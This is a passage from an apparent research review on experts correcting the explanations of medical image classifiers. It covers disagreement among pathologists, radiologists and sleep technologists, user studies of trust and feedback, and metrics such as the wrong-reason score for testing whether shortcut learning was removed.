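| Votes from 100 crowd-workers | 32.5% |
| Votes from the four annotators | 40.8% |
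| The other annotators' judgements of the explanations | 46.5% |
| GPT-4's judgements of the explanations | 31.3% |

Colleagues who had read the explanations did somewhat better than a count of the four annotators' votes and much better than a count of 100 crowd-workers' votes, but they were still a poor substitute for asking the person who gave the label. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to what current language models could do.

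In this procedure, annotators judged their own explanations alongside everyone else's, so some may have dropped a valid reading because nobody else shared it. Others may have stood by a mistake. A pathologist who misunderstands what loss of polarity means will probably still misunderstand it a month later. The method is therefore better at finding slips than misconceptions, and a writer's confirmation doesn't show that an explanation is correct. The annotators were also mostly master's students judging sentences, and medical experts might behave differently.

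In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the same data to examine how consistent each annotator was. They reduced the influence of the texts' content and trained a classifier to recognise which of the four annotators had written an explanation. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time when given one explanation and 96.4% when given the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. The annotators also differed in which labels they preferred. Annotator 2, for example, chose "neither" most often.

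This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, since random slips would not identify the annotator. But the annotators also differed in how long their explanations were and how often they used words such as "might", so the classifier may have relied partly on writing style. This makes the 96.4% weaker evidence that the annotators reasoned in four different ways.

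Developers should record who made each correction to an explanation. They can learn little from a single rejected feature. But if the same pathologist rejects it in 50 biopsies and colleagues accept it in theirs, the developers have found a difference of opinion.

### Training on reasons that pathologists dispute

A developer can also keep every expert's reasons and train on all of them. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and Mehrtens (2025) did this with a model called GleasonXAI in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by Gleason patterns, which now run from 3, where the tumour still forms recognisable glands, to 5, where it forms almost none. A team of 54 pathologists from ten countries worked on 1,015 tissue images. For each image, three of them outlined areas and chose a description for each, such as "poorly formed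 glands", from a list. Every description belongs to one Gleason pattern, so it serves as a reason for the grade.

The pathologists agreed less as the descriptions became more specific. The first two columns of figures give the share of tissue pixels with matching annotations. The last gives the range of Fleiss' kappa across groups of three pathologists, calculated from what they found anywhere in an image.

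| Level of description | All three agreed | At least two agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 61.3% | 97.5% | 0.23 to 1.00 |
| Explanation | 45.4% | 86.4% | −0.05 to 0.86 |
| More detailed explanation | 30.0% | 67.8% | −0.22 to 0.85 |

Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a longer list gives people more ways to differ. The pathologists also saw an existing Gleason grade for each image, which may have raised their agreement on the pattern. Agreement varied widely between features, with an average kappa of 0.61 for individual glands and 0.145 for single cells.

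GleasonXAI predicts an explanation for every pixel and derives the Gleason pattern from it. The researchers trained it on soft labels, which kept all three pathologists' opinions. Suppose that, for one pixel, the pathologists chose "poorly formed glands", "cribriform glands" (glands with several holes) and "solid groups of tumour cells". A majority vote would have no winner, so the pixel would drop out of the training data. A soft label gives each explanation a third of the weight. The first two explanations belong to pattern 4 and the last to pattern 5, so pattern 4 gets two thirds. The soft label therefore records that the pathologists disagreed more about the reason than about the grade.

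The researchers measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between prediction and reference, divided by the sum of their areas. GleasonXAI scored 0.713 for Gleason patterns, compared with 0.691 for a model trained directly on the patterns. Each figure averages only three training runs on one dataset, so the cautious conclusion is that learning the explanations did not make the grading worse.

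Soft labels made a much larger difference. On a version of Dice that counts each pattern equally, models trained on explanations with one standard loss scored 0.625 with soft labels and 0.168 with majority labels. The two kinds of label did about equally well for models trained directly on the patterns, on which the pathologists mostly agreed.

Even with soft labels, the model never ranked the rarest explanations first. One of them was comedonecrosis, an area of dead cells inside a tumour, which pathologists look for when assessing a patient's risk. For this and three other features, a single pathologist had marked 88% to 95% of the annotated pixels. The model did give such features some probability, but a display that shows only the most likely explanation would hide them. Mittmann and colleagues note that the usual ways of scoring and displaying predictions are not yet adapted to training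 on soft labels.

The pathologists annotated the images before training, and nobody corrected the model's explanations afterwards, so this is supervised learning from explanations without an interactive loop. The soft labels also keep errors along with opinions. If one of three pathologists accidentally picks the wrong item from the list, that item gets a third of the soft label, the same as a carefully considered minority view. Asking pathologists to recheck their own minority annotations, as in VariErr, could remove some of these errors before training.

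### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Experts can also respond to each other's reasons. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied this with 36 sleep technologists in 12 panels of three. Each panel reviewed one patient's overnight recording of brain waves and other signals, assigning each 30-second window to one of five stages, from wakefulness to deep sleep. In 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%), the three technologists did not all agree.

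The technologists then took turns reviewing the disputed windows, once each. For every decision, they had to cite at least one rule from the official guidelines and state how far the evidence met it. They could see each other's reasons but not each other's names. The researchers had first tried in-person discussions, where members who were dominant or seemed more expert swayed the group.

After three rounds, the panels had resolved 2,876 of the disputed windows (63%) and still disagreed on 1,667 (37%). The researchers used a regression to find which factors were associated with a case staying unresolved. The table converts some of the results into odds ratios, where 2 means the odds of staying unresolved were twice as high, with the other factors held constant.

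| Difference within the panel, or type of patient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Only some members cited slow waves, which mark deep sleep | 167 |
| Only some cited low-amplitude, mixed-frequency brain waves | 8.7 |
| Only some had filtered the signal on their screen | 2.3 |
| Members had different amounts of experience | 1.8 |
| Patient had Parkinson's disease rather than being healthy | 2.5 |
| Only some cited a major body movement | 0.06 |

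Disputes over particular features thus predicted disagreement about the sleep stage much better than the technologists' backgrounds did. Schaekermann and colleagues take these disputes as a sign of where the guidelines are ambiguous. However, some of the association is automatic, because people who choose different stages have to cite different rules, and different rules mention different features. A panel that disagrees about deep sleep, for example, will almost inevitably disagree about slow waves. The result still helps to find the part of a guideline that needs work, but the figure of 167 exaggerates how much the reasons explain.

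In the in-person sessions, changing the display settings was sometimes enough to settle a disagreement without argument, presumably because everyone could then see the same thing. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) similarly found that when doctors evaluated a language model's answers to health questions, missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds of disagreement by a factor of 2.55. Questions to which medicine has no clear answer showed no increase, with an odds ratio of 1.01. Supplying the missing information before a discussion therefore seems worthwhile, although missing context and ambiguous wording accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

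A panel can agree on a wrong answer. Discussion changed the share of sleep classified as rapid eye movement (REM) sleep by between −7.5% and +1.4%. Doctors use that share when diagnosing some disorders, so the change could affect patients. The technologists trusted the revised results more, but the study had no independent test of which version was correct.

*Ambiguity-aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis* (Schaekermann, 2020) compared a conventional assistant with one that marks cases likely to divide experts and gives arguments for the competing answers. The ambiguity-aware assistant was a simulation based on real expert discussions. A diagnostic model trained on records of such discussions could in principle do the same, so that a doctor would see a known dispute before accepting one side of it.

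### When two experts correct an explanation in opposite ways

Some of the breast pathologists described earlier took loss of polarity as a sign of atypia, and others took it as a sign that there was none. Suppose two of them correct a model that computes its diagnosis from named concepts. One sets the weight of this feature to 2 and the other to −2. For a biopsy that shows the feature and has otherwise evenly balanced evidence, the developer's choice has these effects:

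| Correction applied | Weight | Chance of atypia |
|---|---|---|
| First pathologist's | 2 | 88% |
| Second pathologist's | −2 | 12% |
| Average of the two | 0 | 50% |
| Weighted 80% to the first and 20% to the second | 1.2 | 77% |

Averaging makes the model ignore a feature that both pathologists consider important. The resulting 50% prediction represents neither opinion. It comes from a dispute about all biopsies of this kind, but it looks like ordinary uncertainty about this one. Averaging makes more sense when experts differ in degree, such as when they draw slightly different outlines around the same drain. If training penalizes marked features, averaging may not produce a midpoint, because a single mark can remove most of a feature's weight.

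*Weighting* helps if one expert is known to be more reliable on the feature in question. Overall reliability is not enough, because someone who excels at recognising invasive cancer may be no better than others at interpreting polarity. If no test can settle who is right, the developer could count how often each expert withdraws a correction on reflection. These counts are better for finding errors than for ranking experts, because a ranking would favour stubborn experts.

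With *separate models*, the developer applies each expert's corrections to a different copy of the model and shows both results, here 88% and 12%, so the dispute stays visible. There is some evidence that separate models also predict well. Schaekermann and colleagues cite work on eye disease by Guan and others, in which a combination of models, each trained on one grader's labels, outperformed a model trained on majority labels. Both were tested against labels that experts had agreed on through discussion.

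A separate model for each expert has the drawback of learning from only one person's corrections. Chen and colleagues trained small language models to imitate each of VariErr's annotators. Showing a model examples or a written profile of an annotator gave limited and unstable results. Training on that person's past answers worked better, and training the model to prefer those answers to other annotators' valid answers to the same question helped further. Separate models probably need a substantial record of each expert's corrections. They also leave the doctor to choose between two answers for the same patient.

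*Referring the case to discussion* can uncover an error or a missing piece of information, which the other three options cannot do. It also takes a lot of the experts' time. In the sleep study, the researchers allowed about three hours per technologist to classify a single night and review it once. A hospital could reduce this time by referring only cases where the experts' separate models would lead to different treatment.

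The developer's next step depends on the outcome. If a pathologist withdraws a correction, the developer can delete it. If both pathologists are right, but about different kinds of biopsy, they can name the feature that distinguishes the two kinds, and the model can learn a rule for each. If they need another stain or a clearer image, the developer can set the case aside until they have it.

When the experts still disagree, developers often impose an answer. The radiologists in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* exchanged anonymous comments for up to two rounds, with up to three more in one part of the study, and a majority vote decided any remaining disagreements. That gives every image a label, but storing the votes and both reasons too would take little extra effort and would let the next developer see which labels the radiologists never agreed on.

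## How well people correct explanations

Researchers usually test correction methods with simulated users, which always correctly identify the errors in an explanation. Real people may overlook a bad explanation, "correct" a good one, or trust the model so much that they stop checking. Several controlled experiments have measured how people behave, mostly with lay participants and simple tasks such as finding a face in a photograph.

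### When the model's mistakes come early or late

The order in which users see a model's mistakes could affect their corrections. A radiologist may become suspicious of good explanations after seeing ten bad ones, or stop looking closely after seeing ten good ones. Pesenti and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 713 online participants.

In the first study, 359 people each saw 40 blurred photographs of a face. A box on each photograph supposedly showed which part of the image had led a classifier to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face, and they couldn't resize it. There was no classifier, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves, 24 exactly on the face and 16 wrongly. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face, and the rest missed it completely. All participants saw the same images, but the wrong boxes came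 mostly early for some, mostly late for others and evenly throughout for the rest.

The researchers measured *accuracy* as the share of the face that the participant's final box covered, and *agreement* as the share of the model's box that it covered. Participants then rated their confidence in the model on four seven-point scales.

| | Mistakes mostly early | Mistakes spread evenly | Mistakes mostly late |
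|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes, first half and second half | 40%, 80% | 60%, 60% | 80%, 40% |
| Participants' accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, easy images | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, hard images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average rating of the model, out of 7 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

A participant who found every face perfectly would still have had an agreement of 0.125 with the model's wrong boxes, because half of those boxes covered a quarter of the face. On easy images, people's agreement was close to that. On hard images, they stayed closer to the model's wrong boxes, but less so if they had seen most of its mistakes early. Seeing the mistakes early made people slightly more critical of wrong boxes, by about a twentieth of the box's area, and this was the only clear effect of order. Their ratings of the model did not differ with the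 order, so they were probably unaware of the effect.

The second experiment tested whether impressions of a model carry over after an update. In a first session of 40 images, 354 people saw a model that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. They then waited five seconds while the researchers supposedly updated it with everyone's feedback. The second session was the same for everyone, with 60% of the boxes correct. Accuracy in that session averaged 0.78 in all three groups, and agreement was between 0.61 and 0.63. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. In both experiments, order also slightly changed the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong boxes, but the pattern was inconsistent and may be noise.

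The researchers conclude that order effects are not a significant problem for explanatory interactive learning. That is reasonable for this task, since a large effect would have shown up in groups of about 120 people. Image difficulty mattered much more. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on hard ones. Even when the box on a hard image was already exactly right, participants' final boxes covered only 0.67 of the face on average, so people often moved a correct box to a worse place. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked participants to move any box that could be even slightly better positioned. Training a model on such corrections would steer it away from valid evidence.

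The task also left out the hardest part of correcting a medical explanation. Participants only had to find faces, which everyone recognizes and which had known locations. A radiologist has to decide whether a faint line is evidence of a collapsed lung at all, and there may be no true answer to check that decision against. Because the model was fictitious, the experiments also can't show whether the corrections would have improved a real one. The order effect appeared on the images that were hardest to judge, so it could be larger on disputed cases, and showing cases in random order is a simple precaution against it.

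### Relying on a model instead of correcting it

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, found that the order in which people saw a model's strengths and weaknesses had a stronger influence. To check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, participants used a tool that searched cooking videos for particular actions and objects. The tool ran on a real model, which recognised some things well and others badly. The researchers arranged the rules so that some participants saw the model's strengths first and others saw its weaknesses first.

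People who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more mistakes, although they had a more accurate idea of what it could do well. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer mistakes, but they underestimated the tool.

Both teams found that early errors made people more critical, and the size of the effect probably differed because the tasks did. Pesenti and colleagues' participants could check every box by looking at the photograph. Nourani and colleagues' participants needed the tool's answers because watching every video would have taken far longer. They also chose their own searches and could not correct the model. A radiologist who reviews explanations is between these two cases because the image is available but the time to study it is limited.

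Expertise may also matter. Nourani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a bad first impression significantly lowered trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system's output. If doctors behave like the first group, experiments with lay people will underestimate the effect of order on them.

### Trust after giving feedback

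Correcting a model may itself change what people think of it. Pesenti and colleagues could not test this because all their participants gave feedback. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, compared people who gave feedback with people who did not. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes around the faces a system had supposedly found. Everyone judged whether each result was correct. About half also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their changes between rounds.

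The system made 18 mistakes in total for every participant, but depending on the participant, its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake makes it easier to remember. Whether accuracy rose or fell had no significant effect on trust, which fits Pesenti and colleagues' results.

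Unlike the others, the people who gave feedback both redrew boxes and believed that the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated these two factors in an experiment with 107 people that reused some of the earlier data. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who redrew boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse over time. The paper's abstract also reports lower trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment, which therefore supports the 2020 finding only weakly.

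The same paper describes two experiments with text, one with 144 crowdworkers and one with 94 students. A simple classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also chose better words. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment.

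Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a model feels different when there is no single right answer, because users are then adapting it to their own view instead of repairing a fault. That would be encouraging for disputed diagnoses, but the text experiments also differed from the photograph experiments in other ways. The word lists showed the classifier's reasons, for example, while the boxes around faces were its answers. And although people could disagree about the best five words, the topic of each passage was never in doubt.

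In both text experiments, people in every group thought the classifier had become more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the experiment with photographs, people thought the system had become worse, although its accuracy also stayed constant. Users' impressions are therefore a poor way to tell whether corrections are working.

### Frustration and false expectations

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, tested explanations and feedback separately and together. In two experiments with 180 people each, participants reviewed 20 emails that a model had sorted into hockey and baseball. The model in the first experiment had learned from 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate, while the one in the second had learned from 200 and was 94.4% accurate. Half of the participants saw the three words in each email that most influenced the model.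 A third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the model's labels, and a third named the three words they considered most useful.

With the poor model, explanations made people more frustrated, less trusting and less willing to use it, apparently because they exposed its flaws. Being able to give feedback had the opposite effects, so people reacted worst when they saw the poor model's explanations but couldn't respond. With the better model, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. However, people who had to name important words without seeing the model's explanations trusted the model less than people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback.

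This may help explain why, in Honeycutt and colleagues' 2020 experiment, giving feedback lowered participants' trust in the system. They also had to make detailed corrections without learning anything about how it reached its answers.

Many people expected the model to improve even when nobody had corrected it. With the poor model, 76% of those who named words expected it to do better on new emails, as did 59% of those who corrected labels and 47% of those who gave no feedback. When the researchers showed participants an email the model had got wrong, 53% of those who had given no feedback predicted that the model would now classify it correctly. Some thought that such programs improve simply by running. A hospital that collects corrections should therefore tell its doctors when, if ever, the model will learn from those corrections. Otherwise, doctors may assume that someone has already fixed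 a fault they noticed last month.

Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback only after the session. On average, feedback on words raised the poor model's accuracy to 86.2%, and feedback on labels raised it to 83.6%. The better model gained only 1.4 percentage points from the words and 0.7 from the labels. Lay people's corrections can therefore be useful, especially when a model has had little training.

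However, participants' feedback helped about as much whether or not they saw the explanations. They could think of good words for hockey without knowing which words the model was using. Feedback without explanations is less likely to work when the model relies on a shortcut, because a radiologist may not think to rule out a chest drain until an explanation shows that the model is using it.

Practice at finding a model's faults may not make people better at judging it. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested a debugging exercise with 234 people who identified fake reviews with an AI system's help. The exercise did not make participants' estimates of the system's performance more accurate or help them rely on it more appropriately.

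### The time corrections take

None of these experiments isolated the time needed for one correction, but the average length of a session gives a rough upper limit.

| Task | Items reviewed | Average session | Session time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 experiment | 90 | 14 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Faces, 2026 experiment | 90 | 11 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Textbook passages, crowdworkers | 45 | 19 minutes | 25 seconds |
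| Textbook passages, students | 45 | 24 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Hockey and baseball emails | 20 | 23 minutes | 68 seconds |

These times include instructions and questionnaires, and are averaged over people who corrected explanations and people who didn't. Among those who read textbook passages, the students took about a quarter longer than the crowdworkers on the same task. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute this to payment. The crowdworkers were paid a flat fee, so they earned more per hour by working faster, while the students could earn only a fixed amount of course credit. A hospital that pays doctors per corrected case might also get hastier corrections.

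Marking 3,000 X-rays at 30 seconds each would take one specialist 25 hours. Having two specialists mark every image independently, to find out where they disagree, would take 50 hours in total before any discussion. Correcting explanations also leaves less time for labelling. Users of the email sorter EluciDebug labelled about a quarter as many messages when they could also edit words.

### Doctors and the pneumonia images

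A project at a German university hospital avoided much of this cost by having crowdworkers do the marking. Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues (2023) describe it in a paper also called *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. Computer scientists, information systems researchers, radiologists and lung specialists developed a network to distinguish between healthy lungs, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia on chest X-rays.

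The first version of the network was 91% accurate on test images from the same public collection. Its explanations showed that it was using the letter R, which radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's right side, as a sign of COVID-19. The doctors recommended which parts of the body the network should use, and crowdworkers outlined the torso, lungs and throat on nearly 3,000 images after watching an instruction video. The team then retrained the network with a penalty for using anything outside the outlines, and accuracy rose to 94.5%.

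Four doctors and six researchers examined the new explanations in a video meeting. The doctors wondered why the network highlighted areas around the shoulders, and recognised features of bones that were still growing. The team checked the source of the images and found that all the healthy and viral pneumonia X-rays came from children, while most of the COVID-19 X-rays came from adults. The network could therefore get many answers right by recognising a child's skeleton.

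The researchers needed the doctors' knowledge because they had not noticed anything odd about the shoulders themselves. But outlines could not have solved the problem, since a patient's age is visible inside the body as well as outside the marked area, so the team had to change the data. A network trained only on the children's X-rays distinguished healthy lungs from viral pneumonia with 93.9% accuracy. For the original three-way task, the team took healthy and pneumonia images from a different collection, and accuracy fell to 67.2%. On COVID-19 images from another hospital, that network often confused COVID-19 with other kinds of pneumonia. The team stopped there and planned to collect better data.

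Pfeuffer and colleagues reported accuracy and similar measures for each version. The rise from 91% to 94.5% is not good evidence that the outlines helped, because the test images contained the same difference in age. The team did not report how long the doctors spent on each case or how often they agreed. The doctors examined the explanations as a group, so it is also unclear whether each doctor alone would have noticed the growing bones.

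Even the doctors could not confidently correct some of the explanations. The network repeatedly highlighted clouds of dots in the lungs of COVID-19 patients. Pfeuffer and colleagues suggest that these might reflect changes in the blood vessels that people find hard to see on an X-ray. The dots might equally be another accidental pattern in the data. A doctor who marked them as irrelevant could therefore make the network ignore a real sign of the disease, but leaving them unmarked might let it keep using a shortcut.

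### What lay users can't tell us about experts

In the experiments, lay people corrected explanations well when the right evidence was easy to recognise, even if the model's mistakes came in clusters. They did worse when the evidence was hard to see, and they were poor judges of whether the model was improving.

Experts know more but work on harder cases, and their firmer opinions could make them more consistent or more stubborn. None of the experiments above measured how often two specialists would make the same correction, or whether one specialist would repeat it a month later. The pathologists who annotated prostate images for GleasonXAI agreed less about their reasons than about the grade, which suggests corrections to explanations could vary more than labels do. But they were describing images, and may behave differently when a model has already suggested a reason.

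Researchers could test the influence of that suggestion without knowing the right answer. They could randomly split radiologists into two groups and show both the same disputed X-ray, with the faint line highlighted for one group and a different region for the other. Both groups would then correct the explanation. If the first group kept the line more often than the second added it, the corrections would partly reflect what the model had shown. Training the model on those corrections could then reinforce its existing reasons while appearing to add expert knowledge.

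## Measuring whether a correction changed the model

After retraining a model on radiologists' corrections, a developer has to check whether it still relies on the chest drain. The people who made the corrections are poor judges of this, and the usual test score can be badly misleading. One of the uncorrected networks in Delzer and Bender's comparison classified 99.0% of its held-out tissue images correctly. In those images, as in the training data, the hospital an image came from nearly always predicted whether it showed cancer. On test images where the hospital was unrelated to the diagnosis, the network scored 55.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

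### Accuracy when the shortcut no longer helps

If the developer knows the shortcut, the simplest test is accuracy on images where the shortcut doesn't help. The developer can remove the shortcut, scramble it so that it has no relation to the label, or reverse its relation to the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes the reversed design, in which a feature is associated with the disease in training and with its absence in testing. A model that uses only the shortcut falls to chance level when the shortcut is scrambled and below chance when it is reversed, so scores from the two designs are not comparable.

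A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on one group, so researchers also report accuracy for the worst of the four groups (each class with and without the shortcut). In one of Delzer and Bender's tests, retraining a network's last layer on balanced data raised its average accuracy across the four groups from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered its worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%.

Measuring worst-group accuracy reliably requires enough rare cases. Delzer and Bender kept only two validation images in each rare group in most of their datasets, to imitate a hospital with little data. Accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the four-group average by 12.5 points. They used this average to choose the settings for most methods, and concluded that the choice was unreliable. One method improved from 79.6% to 86.8% when they replaced the true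 group labels with slightly wrong ones.

Someone also has to know which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images by clustering the network's explanations, but this worked well only for a very simple shortcut. On photographs of faces with a watermark, the clustering put 30 unsmiling faces in the rare group, but only 6 belonged there.

### The wrong-reason score

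A developer can also measure whether the explanation still highlights what the user marked. Friedrich and colleagues introduced the *wrong-reason score* for this in 2022:

wrong-reason score = (marked pixels that the explanation highlights) / (all marked pixels)

To calculate the score, a program sets negative explanation values to zero, rescales the rest to a range of 0 to 1, and counts a pixel as highlighted if its value is above a threshold, which is the average pixel value across the explanations of the test images. Suppose the user marked four pixels, their rescaled values are 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the threshold is 0.25. Two of the four pixels are above the threshold, so the score is 50%.

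The score has no term for the rest of the image, so a model could score 0% by using a different shortcut. Because of the rescaling, the score also doesn't measure how much the marked region changes the prediction. A region with very little influence can still score highly if the rest of the image has little influence too.

### Six methods on three datasets

Friedrich and colleagues used both measures in the first systematic comparison of methods for learning from corrected explanations. They tested six methods: four penalties, each applied to a different kind of explanation; HINT, which rewards the model for using relevant regions; and CAIPI, which trains it on counterexamples. Two datasets showed digits and clothing with planted grey squares (Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST). The third had about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, with coloured patches beside some of the benign ones.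 The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, on test images whose squares were scrambled or that had no patches.

| Correction | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
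| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Network trained without the shortcut | 98.8% | 89.1% | not available |

Every method worked on the digits. On the clothing, three methods came close to the accuracy of a network trained without squares, two recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, and HINT had no effect. These are best-case figures because the researchers used accuracy on the test images to choose the strength of each penalty or reward, which a hospital that knew of no shortcut-free images could not do.

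Training on the digits took 96 seconds without correction, 178 with counterexamples, 492 with the gradient penalty and 1,009 with influence functions.

No method raised accuracy on the skin lesions, but several moved the explanations away from the patches. The next table gives wrong-reason scores measured with three explanation methods.

| Correction | Digits: gradients | Digits: Grad-CAM | Digits: LIME | Skin: gradients | Skin: Grad-CAM | Skin: LIME |
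|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Penalty on gradients | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| Penalty on influence functions | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% | 17.2% | 28.5% | 58.0% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% |

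Friedrich and colleagues conclude that corrections can improve explanations even when accuracy stays the same. For the skin lesions, the clearest example is the Grad-CAM penalty, which lowered all three scores substantially, whereas counterexamples hardly changed any of them.

Another of their results casts doubt on whether the networks stopped using the patches. They made two test sets with the same cancers, one with patches beside the benign lesions and one without. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% with patches and 88.4% without, a gap of 4.6 points. If a correction had reduced the network's reliance on patches, the gap should have narrowed. It narrowed to 3.9 points with the Grad-CAM penalty but widened to 6.1 with the gradient penalty. The gap is only a rough guide to that reliance, because the patched lesions may also be easier to classify for other reasons.

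After the gradient penalty, the network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a potential shortcut the researchers had not known about. Correcting one shortcut can therefore reveal another, but a test designed around the patches wouldn't show whether the network had switched to the corners.

### Missed cancers behind a better score

Overall accuracy can hide differences between groups of images. A later comparison, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023), also tested corrections on skin lesions with patches, but reported accuracy separately for three groups. Its best method added *robust training* to the gradient penalty. For each image, robust training searches for the change to the marked region that most harms the prediction, and trains the network to give the right answer despite it. The last column of the table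 below averages the two groups that have no patches.

| Correction | Benign with patch | Benign without patch | Cancer | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Penalty on gradients | 99.0% | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 98.9% | 72.1% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Robust training and gradient penalty | 98.8% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

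The uncorrected network had apparently learned to predict cancer when there was no patch. With the gradient penalty, it classified more of the unpatched lesions as benign. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.2%, but the network missed 37% of the cancers instead of 20%, and it was no better at telling cancers from benign lesions when neither had a patch. Even the best method improved its ability to tell them apart by only about two points, averaged over three runs.

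The ranking of the methods also depends on the test data. Heo and colleagues made a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the shortcut filled half the image and could be on either side. The uncorrected network had an accuracy of 15.1%, and correcting it with contextual decomposition gave 14.5%. The gradient penalty, which had restored full accuracy when the shortcut was a small square, reached only 72.5%. Combining it with robust training raised accuracy to 96.9%.

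### Overfitting to the explainer

On the digits, the gradient penalty scores 0% when explanations are computed with gradients and 32.1% when they are computed with LIME. Friedrich and colleagues describe this gap as overfitting to the explanation method used in training. The penalty minimises almost the same quantity that the gradient-based score measures, so a score of 0% shows that training met its objective, but it is much weaker evidence that the prediction no longer depends on the square.

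The gradient penalty can be zero even when the model still depends on the penalized feature. Suppose a feature *s*, such as the brightness of a patch, is always 0 or 1 in the training images, and the model's score is 3*s*² − 2*s*³. The gradient is 6*s* − 6*s*², which is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero too. Yet changing *s* from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1. Heo and colleagues produced a similar failure in a small network. Its gradient for the marked feature was close to zero at every training point, but its output still varied with that feature. Forcing the whole network to respond more smoothly fixed this, but may also weaken its response to valid evidence.

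An explanation method can also exaggerate how much a corrected network still relies on a shortcut. In 2023, Friedrich and colleagues penalised gradients, Grad-CAM and influence functions together. The corrected network's gradient-based score was 0% and its Grad-CAM score 3.5%, but its LIME score was still 27.9%. The network's accuracy suggests that it relied on the squares less than the LIME score implies. To interpret that score, a developer would need to know what LIME highlights in a network that never had a shortcut to learn.

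### Meaningless and incomplete masks

If a correction works because of what the user marked, a meaningless mark should have no effect. Friedrich and colleagues tested this with masks over a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge of each image, away from the object and the grey square. They also tried incomplete masks that covered half of the square (or, for HINT, half of the object). The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, compared with no correction.

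| Correction | Digits: correct mask | Digits: half mask | Digits: meaningless mask | Clothing: correct mask | Clothing: half mask | Clothing: meaningless mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on gradients | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Penalty on influence functions | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
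| Penalty on contextual decomposition | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

On the digits, contextual decomposition gained 17.8 points from meaningless masks and 18.2 from correct ones. Nearly all of its improvement must therefore have come from some side effect of the penalty rather than from the user's knowledge.

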